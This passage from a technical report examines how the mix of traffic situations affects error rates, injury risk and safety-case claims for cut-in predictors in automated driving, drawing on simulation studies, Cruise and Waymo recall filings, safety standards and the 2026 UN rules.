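The class mix can also determine which error causes more collisions. Suppose one missed cut-in in 10,000 ends in a collision, the car brakes hard for one false warning in 20, and one in 10,000 of those hard brakings leads to a rear-end collision. Needless braking then causes 6 collisions per 100,000 hours on each road, while missed cut-ins cause 2.5 on the quieter road and 10 on the busier one.

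Engineers can also start from a tolerable rate of harm and work out how accurate the predictor must be. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes setting a maximum hourly rate for events of each severity and recording how often each type of scenario occurs. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) estimates that matching the average German driver would require fewer than one accident per 100,000 hours. If a developer allowed missed cut-ins to cause a tenth of those accidents, and one miss in 10,000 led to an accident, the predictor could miss only one cut-in every 100 hours. It would then need a recall of 99.8% at 5 cut-ins an hour and 99.95% at 20.

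A predictor with a small error rate can still make frequent errors. *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees* (Chen, Rosolia and colleagues, 2020) describes a predictor, trained on data from US-101, that lists the possible paths of a vehicle over the next three seconds. With the most calibration data, the list omitted the actual path in 0.016% of test cases. At that rate, a car with six neighbours would face about 1.2 unpredicted movements an hour, since an hour contains 1,200 three-second periods.

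### An injury estimate from Dutch traffic

Chen and colleagues point out that an unpredicted manoeuvre does not necessarily cause an accident, and that the link between the two needs further research. In *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021) estimate the chance of injury for a simpler system, an adaptive cruise control with a human driver as backup.

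The researchers used 63 hours of driving by 20 experienced drivers on a set route with urban roads, rural roads and highways. The recordings contained 297 cut-ins, or 4.71 an hour. For each cut-in, the researchers measured the gap, the speed of the vehicle cutting in and the speed of the car behind it. They estimated a smooth probability distribution from these measurements so that they could simulate plausible cut-ins that were absent from the recordings.

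Most of the 10,000 simulated cut-ins were harmless, so the researchers took the 200 most critical ones and simulated more cases like them. To remove the bias from choosing dangerous cases, they weighted each result by how likely the case was in real traffic relative to how often they had sampled it. They then used a formula fitted to past rear-end crashes to convert the change of speed in each collision into a probability of at least moderate injury.

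The table compares cut-ins with two other situations from the same study. The injury probabilities per encounter for cut-ins and slower vehicles are calculated from the hourly figures.

| Situation | Encounters per hour | Injury probability per encounter | Expected injuries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 20.6 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Cut-in | 4.71 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ |
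| Approaching a slower vehicle | 4.62 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Cut-ins made up about 16% of the encounters but 75% of the estimated risk, with one injury every 57,000 hours. Much of the difference is due to the backup driver, whose intervention reduced the chance of injury by a factor of about 40 when the vehicle ahead braked but barely changed it in cut-ins.

The simulated cruise control has no manoeuvre predictor and responds only once the other vehicle enters its lane. Its result is therefore a rough estimate of the risk when a car predicts no cut-ins. If a predictor predicted 95% of cut-ins and the car avoided every injury in those cases, the risk would fall by 95%, provided that the missed cut-ins were a random sample. But a sudden, close cut-in is probably harder to predict and more dangerous. If the missed 5% accounted for half of the injuries, the risk would only halve. The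 chance of a collision in the risk formula must therefore be estimated from missed cut-ins, not from all cut-ins.

The absolute figures are uncertain because the simulated vehicles hold their speed after cutting in, and the models of the cruise control and the driver are simple. The injury formula, as printed, also gives people wearing seat belts about 3.5 times the odds of injury of people without them, presumably because of a sign error. That error affects the hourly rates more than the comparison between situations.

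de Gelder and colleagues also checked whether the hourly rate of cut-ins was constant. If it had been, and the cut-ins had been independent, the number per hour would have followed a Poisson distribution, but the recordings clearly did not fit one. The researchers suggest that the rate depends on the road layout, the driver and the time of day, among other things. A developer would have to estimate it again wherever these differ.

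The estimate also depends on how a cut-in is defined. For a similar risk estimate, *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (2025) extracted 2,916 cut-ins from highD, or about 6.6 per vehicle-hour. Krajewski and colleagues counted only 850 in the same recordings, or 1.9 per vehicle-hour, partly because they included only cut-ins from the right. Multiplying a miss rate measured under one definition by an hourly rate from the other could make the estimated number of misses wrong by a factor of more than three.

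Even under a common definition, some cut-ins can be more dangerous than others. Alhuraish and colleagues found that 68% of the cut-ins ahead of Waymo vehicles left a gap of less than 10 m, compared with 52% ahead of human-driven vehicles. Gaps of less than 5 m were less common ahead of Waymo vehicles (9%) than ahead of human-driven ones (14%). The gap alone does not determine the risk, because a vehicle that cuts in closely will soon pull away if it is faster than the one behind it.

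### Errors that last

Estimating harm per hour requires counting whole events, but many published error rates are per frame. Suppose a predictor misses 5% of cut-in frames, and the car needs one correct prediction in the last two seconds to react in time. At 25 frames a second, the predictor has 50 chances. If the errors were independent, the probability of missing all 50 would be 0.05⁵⁰, or practically zero. If the predictor instead misses every frame of some cut-ins and none of the others, the car reacts too late in 5% of cut-ins.

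Real errors are much closer to the second pattern, because successive frames are nearly alike. If a lorry hides part of a vehicle, or the vehicle's driver moves over unusually slowly, the cause of the error can last for seconds. False warnings cluster in the same way.

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) calculates how frame-by-frame errors affect a whole manoeuvre. In its example, a car approaches a fixed spot on the pavement that may hold a pedestrian, another object or nothing. The car must stop just before the spot if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop otherwise.

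At each step, the calculation draws a label at random, using the confusion matrix column for the true class. The controller treats the label as correct and changes the car's speed by at most one unit. It prepares to stop for "pedestrian", slows to a crawl for "object" and speeds up for "empty". The car's position and speed then form a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. Standard software can compute the probability that such a chain satisfies the rule.

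In one matrix, the classifier labels a pedestrian correctly in 10 of 15 cases (a recall of 67%), labels the pedestrian as an object in 2 and detects nothing in 3. A car that starts at the top speed of 10 has to slow down at every step to stop in time. It stops correctly only if the first nine labels are each "pedestrian" or "object" and the last is "pedestrian". The probability of this is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%. (The paper prints 0.895 instead of 0.0895.)

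This result assumes a new, independent error at every step. If the first label persisted throughout the approach, the car would stop correctly in 67% of cases. Assuming independence lowers the car's estimated performance here because the car needs a long run of good labels. It raised the estimate in the cut-in example, where one good frame was enough. Whether independence is a cautious assumption therefore depends on how the planner uses the predictions.

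The method uses the class mix only at the end. Badithela and colleagues calculate the probability that the car obeys the rule separately for each true class, and note that these probabilities can be combined if the class frequencies are known. At a top speed of 1, only the last label matters, and the car obeys the rule in 67% of cases with a pedestrian, 87% with an object and 80% with neither. The average is 78% if the three classes are equally common. If pedestrians make up 1% of cases and objects 5%, the average rises to 80%, although the figure for pedestrians is still 67%.

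They also vary precision and recall, and find that higher recall makes the car more likely to stop both for pedestrians and for no reason. But they assume that one case in three is a pedestrian when they convert precision to error rates. With that share of pedestrians, a classifier with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.8 has a false positive rate of about 11%. If only 1% of cases were pedestrians, the same classifier's precision would be about 0.07.

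Popov and colleagues model a missed hazard as a state that lasts for some time. Their model divides driving into eight states: at an intersection or between intersections, above or below 15 m/s, and with or without a hazard that requires braking. They used recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads to estimate how often vehicles move between these states. When a hazard appears, the car overlooks it with a fixed probability. If it does, it notices the hazard 0.8 to 2.9 seconds later on average, depending on the state, which may be too late to avoid an accident.

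When the probability of overlooking a hazard in any state was 0.001, the chance of an accident within 9,100 hours was about 0.1% for a serious accident and 0.12% for a minor one. Reducing that probability to 0.0001 cut both chances by a factor of about ten. Above 15 m/s, overlooking hazards between intersections added more risk than overlooking them at intersections, but below that speed, overlooking them at intersections added more. A miss rate averaged over all driving would hide this difference.

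The model provides better evidence about such comparisons than about actual accident rates, because Popov and colleagues had no data on how often a hazard leads to an accident and tried a range of values instead. Their conclusion that errors in the car's response to correctly detected hazards matter far more than overlooked hazards also depends on the values they chose. In the model, accidents can begin only in states with a real hazard, so it leaves out collisions caused by needless braking. A developer could adapt the model to a new region by replacing the transition rates with local ones. If hazards were twice as common there but otherwise the same, the accident probability would roughly double, as long as it remained small.

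### When a better component leaves harder cases

Many cars have an emergency system that brakes if the main software fails to react. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) shows in a simulation that the share of crashes this system prevents can change when only the main software changes, so a share measured with one version of that software may not hold for another.

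Researchers trained a neural network to drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and saved it at five stages of training. A separate safety monitor used laser scans to detect obstacles and brake. They tested each saved version in 2,400 scenarios with different routes and amounts of traffic. They recorded each trip without the monitor and then replayed it with emergency braking enabled for the last two seconds before any crash. The monitor could therefore prevent crashes but not cause them.

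The table compares the second and fifth training stages in scenarios with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| | Second stage | Fifth stage |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

After the network was trained further, the car crashed 26% less often without the monitor but 18% more often with it. An engineer who combined the new network's crash rate with the monitor's old success rate would have underestimated crashes by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels.

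Terrosi and colleagues explain that the network had learned to handle many of the hazards that the monitor could deal with, so a larger share of the remaining hazards were difficult. The same could happen with a manoeuvre predictor. Suppose it misses 80 gradual and 20 sudden cut-ins over some period, and emergency braking prevents a collision in 99% of the gradual cases and 80% of the sudden ones. That leaves 4.8 collisions on average. An updated predictor misses only 20 gradual cut-ins but 25 sudden ones. Total misses fall by more than half, but the average number of collisions rises to 5.2. Emergency braking is as reliable as before for each type of cut-in, but more of the missed cut-ins are now sudden.

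This is class-prior shift inside the car, because the predictor changes the mix of hazards that reaches the next component. The simulation is only indirect evidence of this, since the researchers did not count the types of hazard at each stage. Their networks were also very immature. Without the monitor, even the best one crashed about once every 3.4 km in the easiest traffic. The researchers present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. The result is still a good reason to test the predictor and the emergency system together after each update.

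### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

The planner has to decide how probable a cut-in must be before the car responds. Let p be the correct probability of a cut-in, M the harm that a response would prevent if the cut-in happens, and F the harm that it would cause if it does not. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M, and responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Responding is better when:

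p × M > (1 − p) × F

p > F / (F + M)

If M is ten times F, the car should respond when the probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. This threshold does not depend on the class mix, because a correct probability already accounts for it. But the relative weight F1 gives the two errors changes with the mix.

If the developer does not correct the probabilities for the road's class mix, the threshold has to move instead. Let r_train and r_road be the ratios of cut-ins to other cases in training and on the road, and let q be the uncorrected output. The car should respond when:

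q / (1 − q) > (F / M) × (r_train / r_road)

The table applies this to the invented predictor, which has normally distributed scores and was trained on equal numbers of cut-ins and other cases. M is ten times F. Costs are per 10,000 cases, in units of one false alarm.

| Share of cut-ins | Best threshold on corrected probability | Best threshold on uncorrected output | Recall | False positive rate | Cost at best threshold | Cost with the threshold for 3% |
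|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.91 | 77% | 1.2% | 348 | 424 |
| 3% | 0.09 | 0.76 | 87% | 2.9% | 685 | 685 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.47 | 94% | 7.1% | 1,267 | 1,601 |

If the developer sets the threshold for the uncorrected output on the assumption that 3% of cases are cut-ins and never changes it, the expected loss is 22% above the minimum when the actual share is 1%, and 26% above it when the share is 10%. Applying the 9% threshold directly to the uncorrected output is a worse mistake. With 3% cut-ins, the car would then respond needlessly in 23% of the cases without a cut-in, and the expected loss would be more than three times the minimum.

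At the best threshold, recall falls from 94% to 77% as cut-ins become rarer. Misses also fall, from 62 to 23 per 10,000 cases, because there are fewer cut-ins to miss. Whether the lower recall is acceptable depends on the safety requirement, since the predictor could meet a limit on misses per hour and still fall below a required minimum recall.

No single ratio of M to F will suit every situation. M is larger when the gap is short and the other vehicle is slower, so the car should respond at a lower probability. M is smaller if emergency braking would prevent most collisions anyway, so the threshold may need to change when the emergency braking system changes. F depends on the response. Easing off the accelerator does little harm if the prediction is wrong, but hard braking with a vehicle close behind can cause a crash. A planner can therefore slow the car slightly at a low cut-in probability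 and brake hard only at a much higher one.

Chen and colleagues focus more on limiting misses because they regard false alarms as merely conservative. That is reasonable if a false alarm only makes the car keep a longer gap. But Terrosi and colleagues note that other vehicles have often hit automated test cars from behind after hard braking, so F should include the risk of a rear-end collision.

### Two recalls after wrong predictions

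Recall filings show that wrong predictions have contributed to crashes on public roads. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes a crash on 3 June 2022 in which one of the company's driverless robotaxis was turning left across oncoming traffic. An oncoming vehicle was travelling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. The robotaxi predicted that the other vehicle would turn right into the robotaxi's path, and braked hard. The other vehicle went straight on and hit the rear of the robotaxi. NBC San Diego reported minor injuries.

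Cruise updated the software in 80 vehicles. It counted one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. That figure excludes wrong predictions that did not lead to a crash, so it is not the predictor's error rate.

The other case involved a pickup truck being towed backwards in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* states that one of the company's driverless cars hit the truck, and identifies the safety risk as incorrect prediction of another vehicle's motion. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (2024) adds that the truck was at an angle across several lanes and a second Waymo car hit it a few minutes later. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists all affected vehicles as updated by 12 January 2024.

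The repeated collision shows that errors can be correlated across a fleet as well as across successive frames. Cars with the same software may make the same mistake when they meet the same unusual vehicle, so counting the two crashes as independent would overstate the evidence they provide about the error rate.

Neither recall is evidence of class-prior shift. The filings do not report a cause or compare how often each manoeuvre occurred in training and on the road. An oncoming driver could go straight on from a turning lane even if this were as rare on the road as in the training data. A truck towed backwards at an angle also looks different from ordinary traffic, which suggests unfamiliar inputs rather than a change in the frequency of familiar manoeuvres.

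## What a safety case can claim about a predictor

A safety case can claim upper limits on the share of cut-ins a predictor misses and the number of false warnings it raises on a specified set of roads. It cannot claim one failure rate for every road, because that rate changes with the class mix. Safety standards and new UN rules require developers to justify their evidence, but let them make most decisions about class frequencies.

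### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the basic safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions; its current edition dates from 2018. Developers rate each hazardous event by its severity and by people's exposure to it and ability to control it. These ratings determine how rigorous development and testing must be. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) outlines ISO 26262 and three newer standards.

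Exposure is the closest thing ISO 26262 has to a class frequency, but its scale is coarse. The top level covers situations that occur on almost every drive. Cut-ins would probably fall in that level whether they happened 5 or 20 times an hour, although a predictor with the same recall would miss four times as many at the higher rate.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a predictor that misses a cut-in without any electronic fault. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers working under the standard test known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to encounter more. That estimate depends on how often each scenario occurs, so it may not hold on roads with different traffic.

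ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts both standards to AI components. UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, provides a structure for examining the evidence behind a safety case. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements taken during use that can show that part of the argument no longer holds.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, guides developers through six stages, from defining a learned component's safety role to testing it in the complete system. Borg and colleagues' application of AMLAS requires the data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. "Balanced" describes the make-up of the data set, including the number of samples in each class. A developer could meet that requirement with equal numbers of cut-ins and lane-keeping cases without ever measuring how common cut-ins are on the road.

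None of these descriptions includes a rule for reporting error rates over a range of class mixes. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) find that automotive standards lag behind general AI standards in reflecting how much AI systems depend on data. ISO/PAS 8800, published at about the same time as their survey, may have narrowed the gap.

### New rules that require a safety case

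On 24 June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, document a safety case, and monitor and report on their vehicles after deployment.

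The rules do not set a pass mark for prediction. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the January draft contained no single performance metric. A report on GlobalAutoRegs of the forum's March session says the drafts rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the adopted version as built around a safety case too. It is therefore largely up to the manufacturer to choose a metric and the authorities to question that choice.

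The rules do not cover assisted driving, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. They would apply to a cut-in predictor in a driverless taxi but not to the same predictor in a cruise control system with a human driver. The Global Technical Regulation takes effect in a country only through that country's own law. At the January session, China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions.

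### Why one failure rate does not transfer

Suppose a predictor misses 10% of cut-ins and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of other cases. If π is the share of cut-ins, the failure rate per classification is:

failure rate = 0.10 × π + 0.001 × (1 − π)

The failure rate is 0.2% when 1% of cases are cut-ins and 1.1% when 10% are. A developer who tested with 1% cut-ins could truthfully report a failure rate below 0.5%, but the claim would be false on any road where cut-ins exceed about 4% of cases.

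Misses also account for a larger share of failures at the second mix (92%) than at the first (half), so an average failure is probably more dangerous on the second road. A useless predictor can have a low failure rate, just as it can have high overall accuracy. One that never reported a cut-in would fail in only 1% of cases at the first mix.

Separate limits on the miss rate and the false positive rate avoid these problems, as long as each class looks the same on both roads.

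### How many cut-ins a claim needs

If a predictor misses a share p of cut-ins, the probability that it catches all of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate after a test with no misses. For small p, this bound is about 3/n, so showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 cut-ins without a miss.

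The table gives exact numbers and the driving time needed at 4.71 cut-ins an hour, the rate de Gelder and colleagues measured in the Netherlands.

| Claimed limit on the miss rate | Cut-ins needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses | Hours of driving with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 6 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 13 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 636 |

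The Dutch recordings contain 297 cut-ins in 63 hours, which would be almost exactly enough to support the 1% claim if the predictor caught every one. Supporting the 99.95% recall calculated earlier for a road with 20 cut-ins an hour would take about 6,000 cut-ins without a miss, or nearly 1,300 hours of recording at the Dutch rate.

The sample size for estimating the miss rate is the number of cut-ins, not time steps, since 300 time steps could come from just three cut-ins. Catching all three would show only, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 63%.

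Separate cut-ins can also resemble one another, for example when they come from the same drive. If 300 cut-ins come from 30 drives and the outcomes within a drive have a correlation of 0.1, they provide roughly as much information as 158 independent ones. The limit then rises from 1% to about 1.9%.

A claim that covers several kinds of road needs even more data. With four kinds of road, a developer needs about 440 cut-ins without a miss on each to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1% on all four.

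The rate of false warnings is easier to measure because lane keeping is so common. If a predictor raises no false warnings in T hours, the rate is below about 3/T per hour with 95% confidence. Most predictors will raise some, and 100 independent false warnings are enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% at the same confidence level.

### When the log does not record the type of failure

Per-class limits require a record of which failures were misses and which were false alarms. Salako and Muhammad examine what an assessor can conclude when a log records only the total number of failures. Their example is a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes, but the analysis applies to any classifier with two outputs.

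In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only what earlier evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the software meets its target. The method then searches all the probability distributions that fit those beliefs for the one that leaves the least confidence in the software once the data are included. Ordinary Bayesian inference instead requires the assessor to give a probability for every possible failure rate before seeing the data.

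In the example, the target is a failure rate of at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per classification, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that the rate is below a chosen limit. Whether the log distinguishes the two types of failure matters only if the monitor fails.

Suppose the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct classifications. The table shows how many more it needs before confidence returns to 95%.

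| What the assessor knows | Further correct classifications needed |
|---|---|
| One failure of unknown type | About 10¹⁰ |
| The type of failure, and a minimum rate for each type | About 10¹³ |
| The type of failure, but only a minimum for the total rate | No number is enough |

A fleet of 10,000 cars, each making ten classifications a second continuously, would reach the first number in about 28 hours and the second after more than three years.

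A simpler invented case shows why the type of failure matters. An assessor is 90% sure that a predictor is good, meaning that it fails once in 100,000 cases and only ever raises false alarms. The other 10% is the chance that it is bad, meaning that it fails once in 1,000 cases, by either a false alarm or a miss. After 10,000 correct classifications and one failure of unknown type, the assessor can be 99.9% sure that the predictor is good. If the log records that failure as a miss, the assessor's confidence drops to zero, because a good predictor never misses.

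Choosing the worst-case distribution therefore does not ensure a cautious conclusion. The guarantee holds only for the assessor's data and statistical model, and a model with a single type of failure leaves out some of the worst possibilities. For incomplete logs, Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the confidence for every possible split between misses and false alarms, then using the lowest result.

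Salako and Muhammad's failure probabilities are shares of all classifications, so they change with the class mix even if the predictor's error rates within each class stay the same. Their analysis assumes a stable operational profile, in which the frequencies of different situations do not change. Unless the model is extended, they limit their results to periods between significant changes in the software or the driving environment.

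They also assume that successive classifications are independent, and test what happens if an assessor doubts this. Confidence then rises at first as failure-free classifications accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. A long run without failures may mean only that the car has been in easy conditions, such as weeks of driving on a quiet highway.

Salako and Muhammad chose these numbers for illustration and did not derive them from a tolerable accident rate, so the numbers are not targets for a real car.

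### Modelling driving conditions separately

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects to safety assessments that treat all test miles alike. He divides driving into conditions and calculates the overall accident rate as a weighted sum:

accident rate = sum over conditions of (share of miles × accident rate in that condition)

The share of driving in each condition and the accident rate in that condition are both uncertain, so each has its own probability distribution. Miles driven in one condition provide evidence about how common that condition is and about its accident rate, but not about accident rates in other conditions.

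Popov illustrates this with five invented conditions. The most dangerous has an expected rate of 6.6 accidents per 1,000 miles and initially accounts for 10% of driving. Five cars then drive 500 miles without an accident, including 127 miles in that condition. The table shows the confidence that the overall accident rate is below each of three limits.

| | Below 1 per 1,000 miles | Below 2 | Below 3 |
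|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 2.8% | 41% | 82% |
| After, with one rate for all miles | 5.4% | 56% | 91% |
| After, with conservative Bayesian inference | 2.8% | 54% | 93% |
| After, with separate conditions | 2.3% | 36% | 76% |

An assessor who treats driving conditions separately becomes less confident after 500 accident-free miles. The expected accident rate falls in every condition, but the estimated share of driving in the most dangerous condition rises from 10% to 23%. As a result, the expected overall rate rises from about 2.3 to 2.5 accidents per 1,000 miles.

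This assumes that the test miles are a guide to future driving. If the developer deliberately chose difficult roads, their share of the test doesn't indicate how often customers will use them. If the shares are held at their original values, the same test lowers the expected rate to about 2.0. Developers should therefore estimate the mix from ordinary use and the error rates from tests, which can include any number of difficult cases.

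Popov also finds that conservative Bayesian inference can lower confidence too much after failures. If the cars have two accidents in the 500 miles, it gives about 0.0001% confidence that the accident rate is below 1 per 1,000 miles, while the model with separate conditions gives 2.2%.

His model assumes accident rates in different conditions are independent. He acknowledges that this may be hard to justify, since a single software fault can cause accidents in several conditions. The examples show that the choice of model can matter, but not how much it matters for real cars.

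In a companion paper, *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (2025), Popov applies the model to individual cars. Each car estimates its own mix of conditions but takes the accident rate in each condition from fleet-wide data. A car that spends most of its time in dangerous conditions could violate a safety claim that holds for the fleet on average. The manufacturer could warn or stop that car without recalling the others.

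The same approach would suit a cut-in predictor. Few cars will record enough cut-ins to measure their predictor's miss rate, but each can soon estimate how many cut-ins it encounters per hour.

### A sample argument for a cut-in predictor

The table sets out a short safety argument with invented numbers. The word "warning" here means a prediction that the planner acts on.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
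| Claim | The predictor misses at most 5% of cut-ins and raises at most 0.5 false warnings per hour for each neighbouring vehicle it tracks. |
| Definition of a miss | The warning starts less than 1.5 seconds before the crossing, or stops before it. |
| Operational design domain | Divided highways, dry daylight, 80 to 130 km/h |
| Range of class mixes | 2 to 20 cut-ins per hour |
| Evidence on cut-ins | 18 misses in 600 cut-ins, or 3.0%, with an upper limit of 4.4% at 95% confidence |
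| Evidence on lane keeping | 208 false warnings in 520 vehicle-hours, or 0.40 an hour, with an upper limit of 0.45 |
| Assumption | Cut-ins and lane keeping each look the same to the sensors on all these roads, however common they are. |
| Evidence for the assumption | Error rates from roads with few and many cut-ins, none of which supplied training data |
| Monitoring trigger | The fleet misses more than 12 of 200 successive cut-ins, or the cut-in rate leaves the stated range. |
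| Response | Cars stop relying on the predictor on the affected roads and keep a gap that is safe without it, while the developer investigates. |

The claim leaves out precision because precision varies over the stated range. With four neighbouring vehicles in view and both error rates at their limits, about 49% of warnings would be correct at 2 cut-ins an hour and 90% at 20. The predictor would miss up to one cut-in an hour at the top of the range. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often a miss leads to harm, so the safety case also needs an argument connecting errors to injuries.

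### Testing the argument

The overall result for the 600 cut-ins may hide a higher miss rate in some places. Suppose 400 happened on ordinary stretches of highway, where the predictor missed 8, and 200 happened near merges, where it missed 10. The upper limits on the miss rate are 3.6% for ordinary stretches and 8.3% near merges, so the data support the 5% claim overall but not near merges. If two thirds of the cut-ins happened near merges instead of one third, the overall miss rate would rise from 3% to 4% without any change in the predictor. The developer could collect more data near merges, set a higher limit there or exclude merges from the claim.

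The key assumption is also hard to confirm. If the true miss rates at two sites were 3% and 6%, tests with 300 cut-ins at each site would produce 9 and 18 misses on average. A standard significance test at the 5% level would detect that difference less than half the time. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the sites are alike. The developer should report the largest difference consistent with the data.

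If the car corrects its probabilities for local class frequencies, recall may differ between roads even if cut-ins look the same on all of them. The developer can allow for this by measuring misses at the strictest setting the car will use and false warnings at the most lenient one. If both are within their limits at those settings, they are also within them at every setting in between.

The monitoring trigger is much more likely to catch large changes than small ones. If the true miss rate stays at 3%, the chance that a given set of 200 cut-ins sets it off is below 1%. That chance rises to about 20% at a miss rate of 5% and about 80% at 8%. One car that encounters 5 cut-ins an hour needs 40 hours to collect 200, while a fleet of 100 needs 24 minutes. Pooling data across the fleet is faster but can hide a problem that affects only a few roads, so the developer should also count misses separately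 for each type of road.

Counting false warnings is difficult once the car acts on them. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. An assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, which depends on a model of how other drivers would have behaved. For this, the log has to include the software version, the driving conditions, the inputs from before the car reacted and the type of each error.

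A car that stops relying on the predictor and falls back to a longer gap may also encounter more cut-ins, although it is still a hypothesis that longer gaps attract them. The developer should therefore show that the fallback gap is safe at the higher cut-in rate, and measure that rate with the fallback switched on.

A software update can invalidate all of this evidence. Ullrich and colleagues note that fine-tuning a network changes its weights, so earlier proofs and tests no longer apply. The sample claim covers one version of the predictor, so the developer would have to repeat the tests for the next version.

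### Comparison with a published safety case

Few developers publish a safety case in full. Borg and colleagues did so for SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. A radar detects an object ahead, and a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then rejects images that look too different from the training data. They designed the system for a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

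The safety case has several strengths. It sets separate limits for missed pedestrians and false detections, and it limits misses in successive images. A separate team ran the final tests using human figures that did not appear in the training data. Anyone can inspect the software, data and argument.

However, SMIRK's error rates depend on the class mix because Borg and colleagues divide errors by the total number of images, including those without a pedestrian. About 97% of the 208,884 test images show a pedestrian. The limit on missed pedestrians within 50 m is 7% of images, so a network that missed every pedestrian would meet it if fewer than 7% of images showed one. But even a perfect network would fail the requirement to detect pedestrians correctly in at least 93% of images within 80 m if only 90% of the images showed a pedestrian.

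The same calculation hides how often the network mistakes a cube or a pyramid for a pedestrian. The published tables imply that about 1,000 test images show one of these shapes, and that the network on its own made this mistake in about 456 of them, which is 46% of the images with a shape but only 0.2% of all images. The safety cage then rejected every shape, but these images come from only 40 simulated scenes. Even if the scenes were a random sample of real situations, which they are not, 40 successes would show only that the false alarm rate is below about 7%.

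The safety cage also rejected some pedestrians. Within 50 m, the number of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 165 to 2,927, or from 0.2% to 3.4% of images showing a pedestrian. In the tables, almost all of the increase comes from one of the three test figures, a male construction worker. The system missed him in about 9% of images within 50 m, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the worker.

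The limit on successive misses is inconsistent. The requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of five-image sequences, but the results section uses 3%. The measured rate with the safety cage was 2.3%, which meets only the 3% limit.

In tests of the complete system, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. It also passed when the researchers repeated the scenarios with small random changes. The 25 scenarios cover different distances, speeds and directions, but they do not reflect how often each combination occurs on real roads, so the results do not give a collision rate.

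Unlike SMIRK's safety case, the sample argument for cut-ins includes a range of class mixes and a trigger based on measured error rates. SMIRK's monitoring checks whether each image looks unfamiliar, but not whether some kinds of pedestrian have become more common. Near roadworks, where most pedestrians might be construction workers, the overall miss rate could rise from about 3% towards 9% even if every worker looked exactly like the one in the test.
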